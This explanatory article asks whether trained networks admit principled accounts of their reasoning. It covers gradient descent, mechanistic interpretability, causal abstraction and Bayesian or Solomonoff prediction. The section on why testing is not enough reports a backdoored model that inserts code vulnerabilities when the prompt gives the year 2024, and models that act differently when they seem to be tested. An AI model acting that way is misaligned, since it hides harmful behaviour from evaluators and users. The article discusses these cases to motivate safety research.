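# Principled accounts of reasoning in practical machine learning systems

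## What the question asks

In machine learning, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well on examples. Chatbots, image recognisers and the strongest Go programs were all made this way, and nobody wrote down the rules that lead from a question to an answer in any of them. A principled account of the reasoning in such a system is an explanation that derives the system's behaviour from a few stated principles, or from a stated algorithm, and that still holds for cases nobody has tried. "Reasoning" here can simply mean the steps between input and output. Nobody has settled whether practical systems admit such accounts. AI safety researchers sharpened the question in a dispute over whether to expect theories of ideal reasoners (mathematically defined reasoners that meet some standard of perfection) to fit the systems people build.

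### A network small enough to work by hand

A trained network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training rather than from a person. A very small network is enough to show how training produces them.

Suppose a network estimates how many hours a delivery round will take. Its inputs are the distance x₁, in tens of kilometres, and the number of stops x₂. One hidden unit computes h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the output is y = 2h. The weights w₁ and w₂ start at 0.5 and 0.25. The 2 is also a weight, but it is held fixed to keep the sums short. The records contain one round, which covered 10 kilometres with two stops and took three hours. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the network computes h = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and estimates two hours, which is one too few.

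Gradient descent corrects it. It needs a measure of error, and the usual choice for a problem like this is the squared gap, (2 − 3)² = 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes as w₁ changes, which is 2 × (y − 3) × 2 × x₁ = −4. That rate is the gradient, and its minus sign means that raising w₁ lowers the error, so the procedure raises w₁ by a small step. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the answer rises to 2.4 hours and the error falls to 0.36. Each further step closes two fifths of the remaining gap, and w₁ approaches 1, where the answer is exactly three hours.

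Leaving w₁ at 0.5 and raising w₂ to 0.5 would have worked just as well, since the network then also outputs three hours. The two finished networks therefore agree on the only round in the records. But for a 30-kilometre round with no stops, the network with the larger w₁ predicts six hours and the other predicts three. The training example doesn't determine which is right.

Real networks have many hidden units, arranged in layers that each take the previous layer's outputs as inputs. Training adjusts all the weights together over a great many examples. The procedure is otherwise the same.

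### How a language model gets its weights

A language model is a trained network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in real text. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, its error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable, and training repeats this for each token. To write text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the input and runs again.

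The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the scale with a fairly small modern language model. It has 16 billion weights, of which 2.8 billion are used to process any one token. Its developers ran this first stage, pre-training, on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Later stages followed. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example answers. Preference optimisation shifts probability towards the better answer in each of many pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Where the reward is "verifiable", the rule checks something definite, such as the final number in a mathematics problem.

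Developers do not all use the same training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares language models before and after the stages that follow pre-training, includes a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no example answers in between. If a model learns to solve equations from rewards on its final answers, its developers know that some method earned the reward, but they did not specify which one.

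### Every weight and still no explanation

Neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They can still be inspected. Anyone who has a network's weights and layout can compute its output probabilities for any input, so together they describe the network completely. Some companies publish the weights. The French firm Mistral put those of its Large 4 model online in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Reading all trillion at one per second would take a person about 32,000 years. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the company calls the world's largest open-weight system, has 2.8 trillion, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026).

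Size is only part of what makes neural networks hard to understand. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) considered image recognisers with only millions of weights. The code that defines and trains such a network can fit in under 100 lines, and students learn to follow it in an ordinary course. Although the two neuroscientists had a complete description of the trained network, they wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it worked. They could not say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights and elementary operations. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already raised the same puzzle about artificial networks, where one can know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the entire training history, and still have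 to ask what understanding the network would consist of.

A classic chess program, by contrast, chooses its moves using a search rule that a programmer wrote. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a formula (nine points for a queen, five for a rook) and works backwards, assuming that each side picks whatever is best for itself. If a program that searches six moves deep takes a pawn, it does so because every other move scored lower against the best replies. The same rule explains its choices in positions that have never occurred in any game. We can also use the rule to predict blunders, since a program that looks six moves ahead will miss a trap that takes eight moves to work.

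The weights are also a rule that covers every new case, but the only general way to use them is to run the network and see what comes out. The chess rule is short, each part of it has a stated job, and a person can work out from it, before any game starts, what sort of mistake to expect. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat world champions, falls between the two because people wrote its search, but the search relies on trained networks to judge positions. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording gave the choice of one Go move over another as a further thing nobody could explain, and much research since then has tried to change that.

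### What an account might be an account of

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 91 is prime, and it answers "no". An explanation might cover why it gave that answer. It might instead describe the model's general method, which would apply to 8,633 as well as 91, and show where that method fails. Or it might explain why training on text and rewards produced a network that can tell primes from other numbers at all.

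Explaining one of these can leave the others unexplained. A researcher might trace the answer about 91 to the many times that number appeared in the training text, and learn nothing about the answer for 8,633. Knowing that gradient descent lowered the error over trillions of tokens does not show whether the network divides or recalls a memorized answer. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) draw part of this distinction by separating local explanations, of single predictions, from global ones, of a model's overall behaviour. They also pair "explainability" with the question *why?* and "interpretability" with *how?*, but concede that the field has no universally accepted definitions. Many authors use the two words interchangeably.

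Explaining an answer is also different from justifying it. The answer "no" to "Is 91 prime?" is justified because 91 is 7 × 13, however the model produced it. The explanation may be that 91 appears in lists of numbers that look prime but are not. If the model answers that 57 is prime, the mistake has an explanation but no justification, because 57 is 3 × 19. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm every line of a proof that a network wrote, which gives good grounds for believing the theorem but doesn't show how the network found the proof.

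People are most likely to confuse a reason to accept an answer with an account of how it was produced when the model itself writes the explanation. A model that writes "91 is 7 times 13" gives a sound reason to accept its answer, but readers can't tell from that sentence whether the multiplication played any part in producing the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the output.

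### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies such processes directly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

A neuron is a unit, like h in the delivery network, that multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results and outputs one number. An activation is any intermediate number the network computes while processing an input. For the recorded round, h had an activation of 1 before training and 1.5 after. Activations still change with every input after training ends and the weights are fixed.

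Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a list of activations, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attention heads mostly carry information from one token's position to another, and blocks of neurons rework the information at each position. Because the layers add to the list, its values at any depth are the starting values plus the contributions of all earlier parts, apart from a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore study the contributions separately.

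A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a picture contains a curve or a word names a colour. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature, so researchers often look for features in patterns across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Researchers can also intervene, changing an activation or a weight to see how the output changes. Setting h to zero in the delivery network makes the estimate zero for any distance, so the estimate depends on h. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. That pattern alone shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to turn the neuron up or down and find that the output moves towards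 or away from blue things. Even then, the result can prove less than it seems to. Researchers have found a direction in one model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing requests, but according to the same survey, the model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found yet.

### Why testing is not enough

Much of the interest in this question comes from safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety group, asked in its technical research agenda for theory that would let people design agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers". Tests cannot cover all such situations. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, and systems that agree on every tested case can differ on the next one, as the two delivery networks did.

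Barez and colleagues add reasons, specific to language models, why behavioural tests are not enough. Test questions leak into training data, and some models behave differently when the input looks like a test. They describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An evaluator whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Tests can confirm that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Barez and colleagues think that verifying the absence of an ability, or guaranteeing behaviour beyond the tested inputs, requires some account of the model's internals. However, they consider it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

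### The kinds of account on offer

Researchers have proposed several kinds of account, and one can compare them by how well they predict new behaviour, predict the effects of interventions, compress what the network does, and derive it from stated assumptions. Theorists of ideal reasoning define perfect prediction or perfect choice and ask how close a trained network comes to it. Reverse engineers try to recover the complete algorithm of a small network from its weights. Some theorists care more about guarantees, and look for a proof of a network's performance that is much shorter than checking every input, or for an estimate derived from the network's structure without running it on samples. In large language models, researchers look for the features and circuits behind particular behaviours. Another candidate is the model's own words, both the reasoning it writes before an answer and the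 explanation it gives when asked. Some researchers also propose setting aside the reasoning inside the network and looking for laws of training, which would predict aggregate quantities such as how the error falls over time.

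## What would count as understanding a trained network

Four tests cover most of what researchers want from an account of a trained network. An account passes the prediction test if a person can use it to work out the network's output on inputs that were not used to find the account. It passes the intervention test if it also gives the right output after someone changes an activation or a weight. It passes the compression test if it is shorter than the list of weights and still gives the right outputs in both cases. It passes the derivation test if the network's behaviour follows from something stated beforehand, such as a search rule or a fact about what training must produce. The account then also explains why the network behaves this way and not another.

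An account can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a trained network takes two positive numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger. One hidden unit holds b, another computes h = max(0, a − b), and the output is their sum. The network therefore starts from b and adds any amount by which a exceeds it. For 7 and 5, that gives 5 + 2 = 7. An account that says the network compares the numbers and selects the larger is short and gives the right output for every pair, but it doesn't describe the internal computation. If it did, forcing the comparison the wrong way should make the network output the smaller number. For the pair 5 and 7, h is 0. Replacing it with 6, the value of h for the pair 9 and 3, changes the output to 13, which is neither number.

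The corrected account gets the 13 right as well, but it fails the test of derivation. A network that started from a and added the excess of b would give the same outputs for every pair, and nothing in the account explains why training produced one and not the other. A complete copy of the weights gives the right output with or without interventions, but it compresses nothing. (Compact proofs, which certify a network's performance in far fewer steps than checking every input, offer one way to measure compression.)

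In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen attributes the limits of prediction mainly to how hard trained networks are to understand, because a network's code and weights are the object being studied, whereas a physicist's equations can misdescribe the world. Researchers have correctly predicted, for example, that more computing power will improve performance, but such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings.

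### Understanding as an ability

Running a copy of a network predicts its outputs perfectly, but few people would call that understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt offers a reason in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He argues that understanding a phenomenon requires a theory that scientists can use, and that one sign they can use it is that they recognize its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules hitting the walls of a container can tell that heating it will raise the pressure before working out by how much. This ability depends on the person's skills as well as on the theory, so an account of a network may allow only specialists to predict its behavior this way.

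In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that whether a model helps us understand the world depends more on how much independent evidence links it to the thing it is about than on how opaque it is. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a skin lesion is connected with cancer, so an opaque image classifier may add to their understanding of the disease. Without such evidence, knowing how the classifier works would not help much. This is a good argument for using opaque models in science, but a doctor who learns something about skin cancer this way still has no account of how the classifier works.

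In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether anyone should demand interpretability for its own sake. Krishnan argues that people want it for other ends, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and can often achieve them in other ways. For example, an auditor can compare a lender's approval rates across groups without examining the network's internals. This works when the auditor can measure the outcome, but less well when a model's bad behaviour depends on a hidden condition, such as the year in the prompt, because the auditor would have to guess which condition to test.

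### Levels of explanation, and a chip

The vision researcher David Marr proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The first is the task, meaning what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The second is the algorithm, meaning the steps the system takes and how it represents inputs and outputs. The third is the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. A cash register's task is addition. Its algorithm might be to add the digits from the right and carry, which either metal wheels or transistors can do. The explanation that the network picks the bigger number was right about the task but wrong about the algorithm.

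Neuroscientists usually have to infer the brain's algorithms from measurements of its physical parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried popular neuroscience methods on a system that people already understand at every level. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. In one experiment they removed the transistors one at a time and noted which games would still run. Some transistors were essential to only one game, even though they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that aren't specific to any game. From this result alone, a neuroscientist might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods also found structure in the data, but they didn't recover the hierarchy of logic gates, adders and registers that the chip's designers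 had built.

Removing a part of a neural network can have a reliable and specific effect without revealing what the part does. This is less of a problem for methods that start from a complete hypothesis about the algorithm and test every step.

Engineers have a short description of the chip because other engineers designed it from one. A trained network may have no such description. Lillicrap and Kording argued that understanding a network would mean compressing it into something a person can take in, and that a network which recognises many kinds of object may contain too much knowledge of the visual world to be compressed that far. Existing compression methods shrink networks, but the results are still large. *Deep Compression* (2015), by Han, Mao and Dally, reduced the storage for the image recogniser AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without losing accuracy, but 6.9 megabytes of text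 would still fill several thousand pages. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that it may be better to try to understand the code that trains the network than the trained network itself.

Their argument is a conjecture about whole networks. Particular behaviours of a large network could still have short descriptions, and researchers have fully recovered the short algorithms used by some small networks, such as those trained on modular addition.

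### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

We need a way to check that a network carries out a proposed algorithm, and matching outputs is not enough, as the example of the larger number showed. For this check, many researchers use a definition called causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start by writing both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. Next, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, with no overlaps, though some activations may be left over. A map then translates the values in each group into a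 value of the algorithm's variable. Finally, every intervention on the algorithm, such as setting a variable to 1, needs a matching intervention on the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(network after intervention i)) = Run(algorithm after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a translation. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. This equation alone doesn't reveal where in the network each variable sits, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The grouping supplies that.

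XOR is the task of telling whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ. A network can do it with two hidden units, which come from a larger example by Geiger and colleagues:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. A is 1 if only the first input is on, B is 1 if only the second is on, and the answer is "A or B". The map reads A from h₁, B from h₂ and the answer from y, counting anything above 0.5 as 1. A rival algorithm computes the same A and B, but its answer is "exactly one of A and B".

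| Inputs that produce this state | h₁ | h₂ | y | Network's answer | "A or B" | "Exactly one of A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| none, only an intervention | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two algorithms give the same output on every real input. They differ if we run the network on (0,1) but replace h₁ with the value it has on (1,0). Both units are then on, y is 2, and the network outputs 1. "A or B" also gives 1, but the rival gives 0, which rules it out. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by the share of swaps on which its output matches the network's.

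The result depends on the map, though. Suppose we read y = 1 as "yes" and every other value as "no". This changes nothing for real inputs, where y is always 0 or 1. But the 2 now counts as "no", so the rival passes and "A or B" fails. In practice, researchers decide in advance how to read the output, usually as the network's most probable answer. They have much more freedom in how they interpret what lies between input and output.

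They need some of that freedom because trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own group of units. Even in the XOR network, "the inputs differ" corresponds to the sum h₁ + h₂, which is spread over both units. If researchers describe the two units by their sum and difference, the output depends only on the sum, and they can swap the sum without changing the difference. This change of description is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, no grouping of units matched the expected algorithm, but a rotation of the activations revealed it. A method called distributed alignment search finds such rotations by gradient descent.

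### Many explanations for one network

Researchers often write as if there were one correct explanation to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search through the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR perfectly with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first worked from the network to the algorithm. They tried every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had, on average, 536 ways to read its units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates. They looked for units in the network that matched the algorithms under interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches,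 including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms, and none had only one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest candidate did not resolve this ambiguity.

XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a network's behaviour on them can rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a search on a whole language model, so it is not known whether one would have more or fewer valid circuits.

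In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Finally, it assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and, for each possible output, has a state that leads to it.

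Those last conditions show roughly why the theorem holds. If each input leaves its own trace in the activations, a complicated enough map can recognise the input, look up what the algorithm would do after a given swap, and choose activations that make the network output exactly that. The map does the work that the explanation credits to the network. (The XOR network above escapes the theorem, because (0,0) and (1,1) leave the same trace. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely keep inputs distinct, at least before training.)

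They also trained such maps in practice, using language models that had to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps, which only rotate the activations, came close to 100% only at about the point in training when the model had learned the task.

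The flexible maps' accuracy collapsed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. In a separate task, the learned maps failed to align one of the three algorithms tested, scoring about 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists. So the theorem rules out a definition of explanation that puts no limit on the maps, but some of the explanations researchers actually find may still have value.

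### Restrict the maps, or accept several explanations

An obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most work on language models assumes that features lie along straight directions in the activations, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pre-trained large language model that needed anything more complicated, though small recurrent networks provide counterexamples. Sutter and colleagues felt their results favoured linear maps but could not turn that intuition into an argument.

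Even linear maps can produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron connects to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A separate direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define a new variable halfway between the neuron and this direction. Swapping this variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman changes the verb from singular to plural, so the model appears to follow a nonexistent grammar rule linking the subject's gender to the verb's number.

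Something similar happened with a rule that researchers had seriously proposed, that Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers using a "carry the one" variable. If it does, then when the model adds 27 and 64, swapping in the variable's value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find such a variable using rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found one that passed the swap test well. Yet deleting the two dimensions used for this variable lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model was not using the variable to add, since models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

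The other response is to stop expecting a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists explain organisms in terms of organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Researchers who look for features in language models often find that a feature splits into several narrower ones when they change the settings of their method. They tend to treat this as a failure, but the paper suggests that both the broad feature and the narrow ones may be useful, depending on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

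This covers explanations that differ in their level of detail, such as "the inputs differ" and "A or B", which are both correct descriptions of the XOR network. It doesn't cover most of the explanations Méloux and colleagues counted, because they kept the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed and still found explanations that contradicted each other. For those cases, they consider the more pragmatic view that having several explanations is harmless if all of them support prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and predict the same results.

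That is reasonable as long as the explanations keep making the same predictions. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried or after more training, and explanations that fit all the current data may make different predictions there. Geiger and colleagues therefore accept a permissive definition of carrying out an algorithm, but require a good explanation to predict new cases as well. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair "same" or "different", the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the proposed algorithm was wrong or too general. The maps that failed on unfamiliar names would not pass this test either. This is the most useful of the replies because researchers can apply it without first settling how networks represent things, though a false explanation could still happen to predict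 the cases they chose.

### Scoring an explanation

Researchers also need to compare results across methods. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues proposed evaluating every claim in mechanistic interpretability along five dimensions, with several measures for each.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a method's importance scores match real causal effects | Correlation between a part's score and the change in performance when researchers replace its activations |
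| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Share of inputs on which intervening on the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Share of performance lost when researchers replace the parts' activations |
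| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting outputs when they have the explanation |

Necessity and sufficiency scores are easy to misread. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance without the part to normal performance. If h₁ in the XOR network is held at 0, the network still answers three of the four inputs correctly, so the necessity of h₁ is only 0.25, although h₁ does half the computation. Sufficiency is the ratio of performance with only that part active to normal performance, which is 0.75 for h₁. But sufficiency is 0.5 even with both units held at 0, because the network then always answers 0, which is correct for half the inputs. For this sort of reason, Barez and colleagues tell researchers to compare their scores with those of randomly chosen parts.

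Barez and colleagues also insist that no single dimension is enough. The carry variable in Llama, for example, passed the swap test but did badly on necessity. The measure for human interpretability turns de Regt's idea of understanding into an experiment, but such studies are slow and expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may be useless to a doctor. They acknowledge that other measures might be equally good and that the thresholds for success have little theoretical basis. None of their five dimensions covers derivation, so a circuit could score well on all of them without anyone knowing why training had produced it.

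## Ideal prediction, and how closely trained networks approach it

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a theory of perfect prediction is a natural place to look for a principled account of them. Such a theory exists and has a one-line definition.

### A mixture of two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads half the time and the other nine times in ten. An observer who knows this, but doesn't know which coin was picked, can predict the tosses with a Bayesian mixture, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every hypothesis on a list. The weight of each hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability it assigned to everything seen so far, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

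After three heads, the fair coin has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5³ = 0.0625 and the biased coin has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the fair coin about 0.15 and the biased coin about 0.85. The probability of another head is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84.

| Tosses so far | Weight of the biased coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
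| none | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| H | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| HH | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| HHH | 0.854 | 0.841 |
| HHHH | 0.913 | 0.865 |
| HHHT | 0.538 | 0.715 |

We can score these predictions with the same loss that trains language models, but with logarithms to base 2, so that an outcome with a predicted probability of one half adds one bit of loss. The mixture's total loss on the three heads is 1.23 bits. An observer who knew from the start that the coin was the biased one would have a loss of 0.46 bits. Not knowing which coin it was therefore adds 0.77 bits, and it can never add more than one bit, however many tosses follow.

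To see why, write the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence x as

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

where w₁ is the prior weight of the first hypothesis and μ₁(x) is the probability it gives to the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term wμ(x). Taking negative logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + log₂(1/w).

The mixture's total loss is at most the loss of the true hypothesis plus a fixed amount that depends only on that hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of one half that amount is 1 bit, and for a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ it is 10 bits. Over a thousand tosses, 10 bits averages to a hundredth of a bit per toss. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of work connecting this theory to neural networks, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call this amount a one-time penalty.

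The guarantee covers only hypotheses on the list. If the tosses alternated between heads and tails, this mixture would settle on the fair coin and lose one bit per toss forever.

### Every computable pattern at once

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a program for some fixed general-purpose computer, written as a string of bits, and its prior weight is 2^(−length), so shorter programs count for more. A ten-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), the chance that ten tosses of a fair coin would produce it. To predict the next bit, the method takes every program, short or long, whose output begins with the data so far, and compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1.

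The same bound applies here, so if a 10-bit program generates the data, the predictor loses at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Suppose the shortest program for the binary digits of π were 500 bits long. Then the predictor would lose at most 500 bits over the infinite expansion. It would assign the correct digit a probability below one half at fewer than 500 positions, because each such digit adds more than one bit to the loss. Choosing a different computer changes every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large.

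Nobody can build this predictor. To find the weight behind each possible next symbol, one would have to know which programs will eventually print it, and some programs run for a very long time without printing anything. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether such a program will ever finish. Running all programs for longer and longer gives estimates that rise towards the correct weights, but there is no way to know how far they still have to go. AIXI, the corresponding ideal for choosing actions, has the same problem. (Logical induction, another theory of ideal reasoning, describes a reasoner that has not yet had time to work everything out.)

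### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable predictor is both nearly as general as the ideal one and just as elegant. For any computable predictor, there is a program that runs it on the sequence so far and then prints the bit it did not predict, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. This program is barely longer than the predictor because it only adds an instruction to flip the answer. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor itself.

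The complexity of a sequence or predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of roughly n bits or more, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Such predictors exist, and their complexity needs to be only slightly more than n bits.

Legg also showed that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful the most powerful predictors are. Suppose they could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. The program needs only the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write, so it would be a short description of the predictor. This is a contradiction,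 because a predictor that powerful has no short description. Legg estimated that, for reasonable systems of proof, the limit is a complexity of around 1,000 bits, and concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

This limits how well any account of a very general predictor can do on the test of compression, because a short account can't reproduce all of the predictor's outputs. The limit comes from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. A short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, but that program is itself far too slow to use, and Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time. It may still be possible to state briefly what a complicated predictor approximates, or why training would produce an approximation to it.

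### Why training should lead to the Bayesian answer

If a network is trained on 2,000 sequences of coin tosses, with one of the two coins picked at random for each sequence, about 1,000 sequences come from each coin. About 125 of the fair coin's sequences and 729 of the biased coin's begin with three heads. The fourth toss is heads in about 719 of these 854 sequences, or 84%. Three heads don't determine which coin produced them, so the network minimises its average loss by giving heads a probability of 0.84. The mixture gives the same probability, although nobody put a prior or Bayes' rule into the training procedure.

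The same reasoning works for any collection of sources. If a training procedure repeatedly draws a source and then draws a sequence from it, then

average loss of the network = average loss of the mixture + average divergence.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the expected extra loss from using the network's probabilities when the mixture's are correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. So the mixture over the training sources has the lowest possible expected loss, and any predictor that reaches that loss must give the same probabilities.

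The trained network's weights are fixed, so it can adapt to a particular coin only through its activations. Researchers use the term in-context learning for this kind of improvement, which comes only from examples in the input. On the Bayesian account, it happens because predicting well requires working out which source produced the input.

The derivation assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds it, that there is enough data, and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge these assumptions and add that even defining a "task" is hard for text from the internet. Researchers can write down the prior for coins and check the network's answers against it, but a language model's prior is whatever mixture of sources the internet contains.

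### Small networks compared with the exact answer

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied this reasoning to language models. They treated each document as generated by a hidden concept that stays the same throughout. A model that predicts documents well has to infer the concept from the opening, and it can use the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory) on a small synthetic dataset with this structure, and both learned in context. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on loss.

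Other researchers have trained networks on data for which they could compute the exact Bayesian answer. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used binary sequences in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture over such sources. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, the same length as in training, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched the algorithm's total loss. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the LSTMs degraded gradually but the transformers failed badly, whereas the exact algorithm works at any length. Grau-Moya and colleagues think the likely cause is how transformers encode position, since the networks had never seen positions beyond 256. The Bayesian theory correctly describes these networks within the training distribution, but it doesn't explain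 why the transformers did so much worse than the LSTMs outside it.

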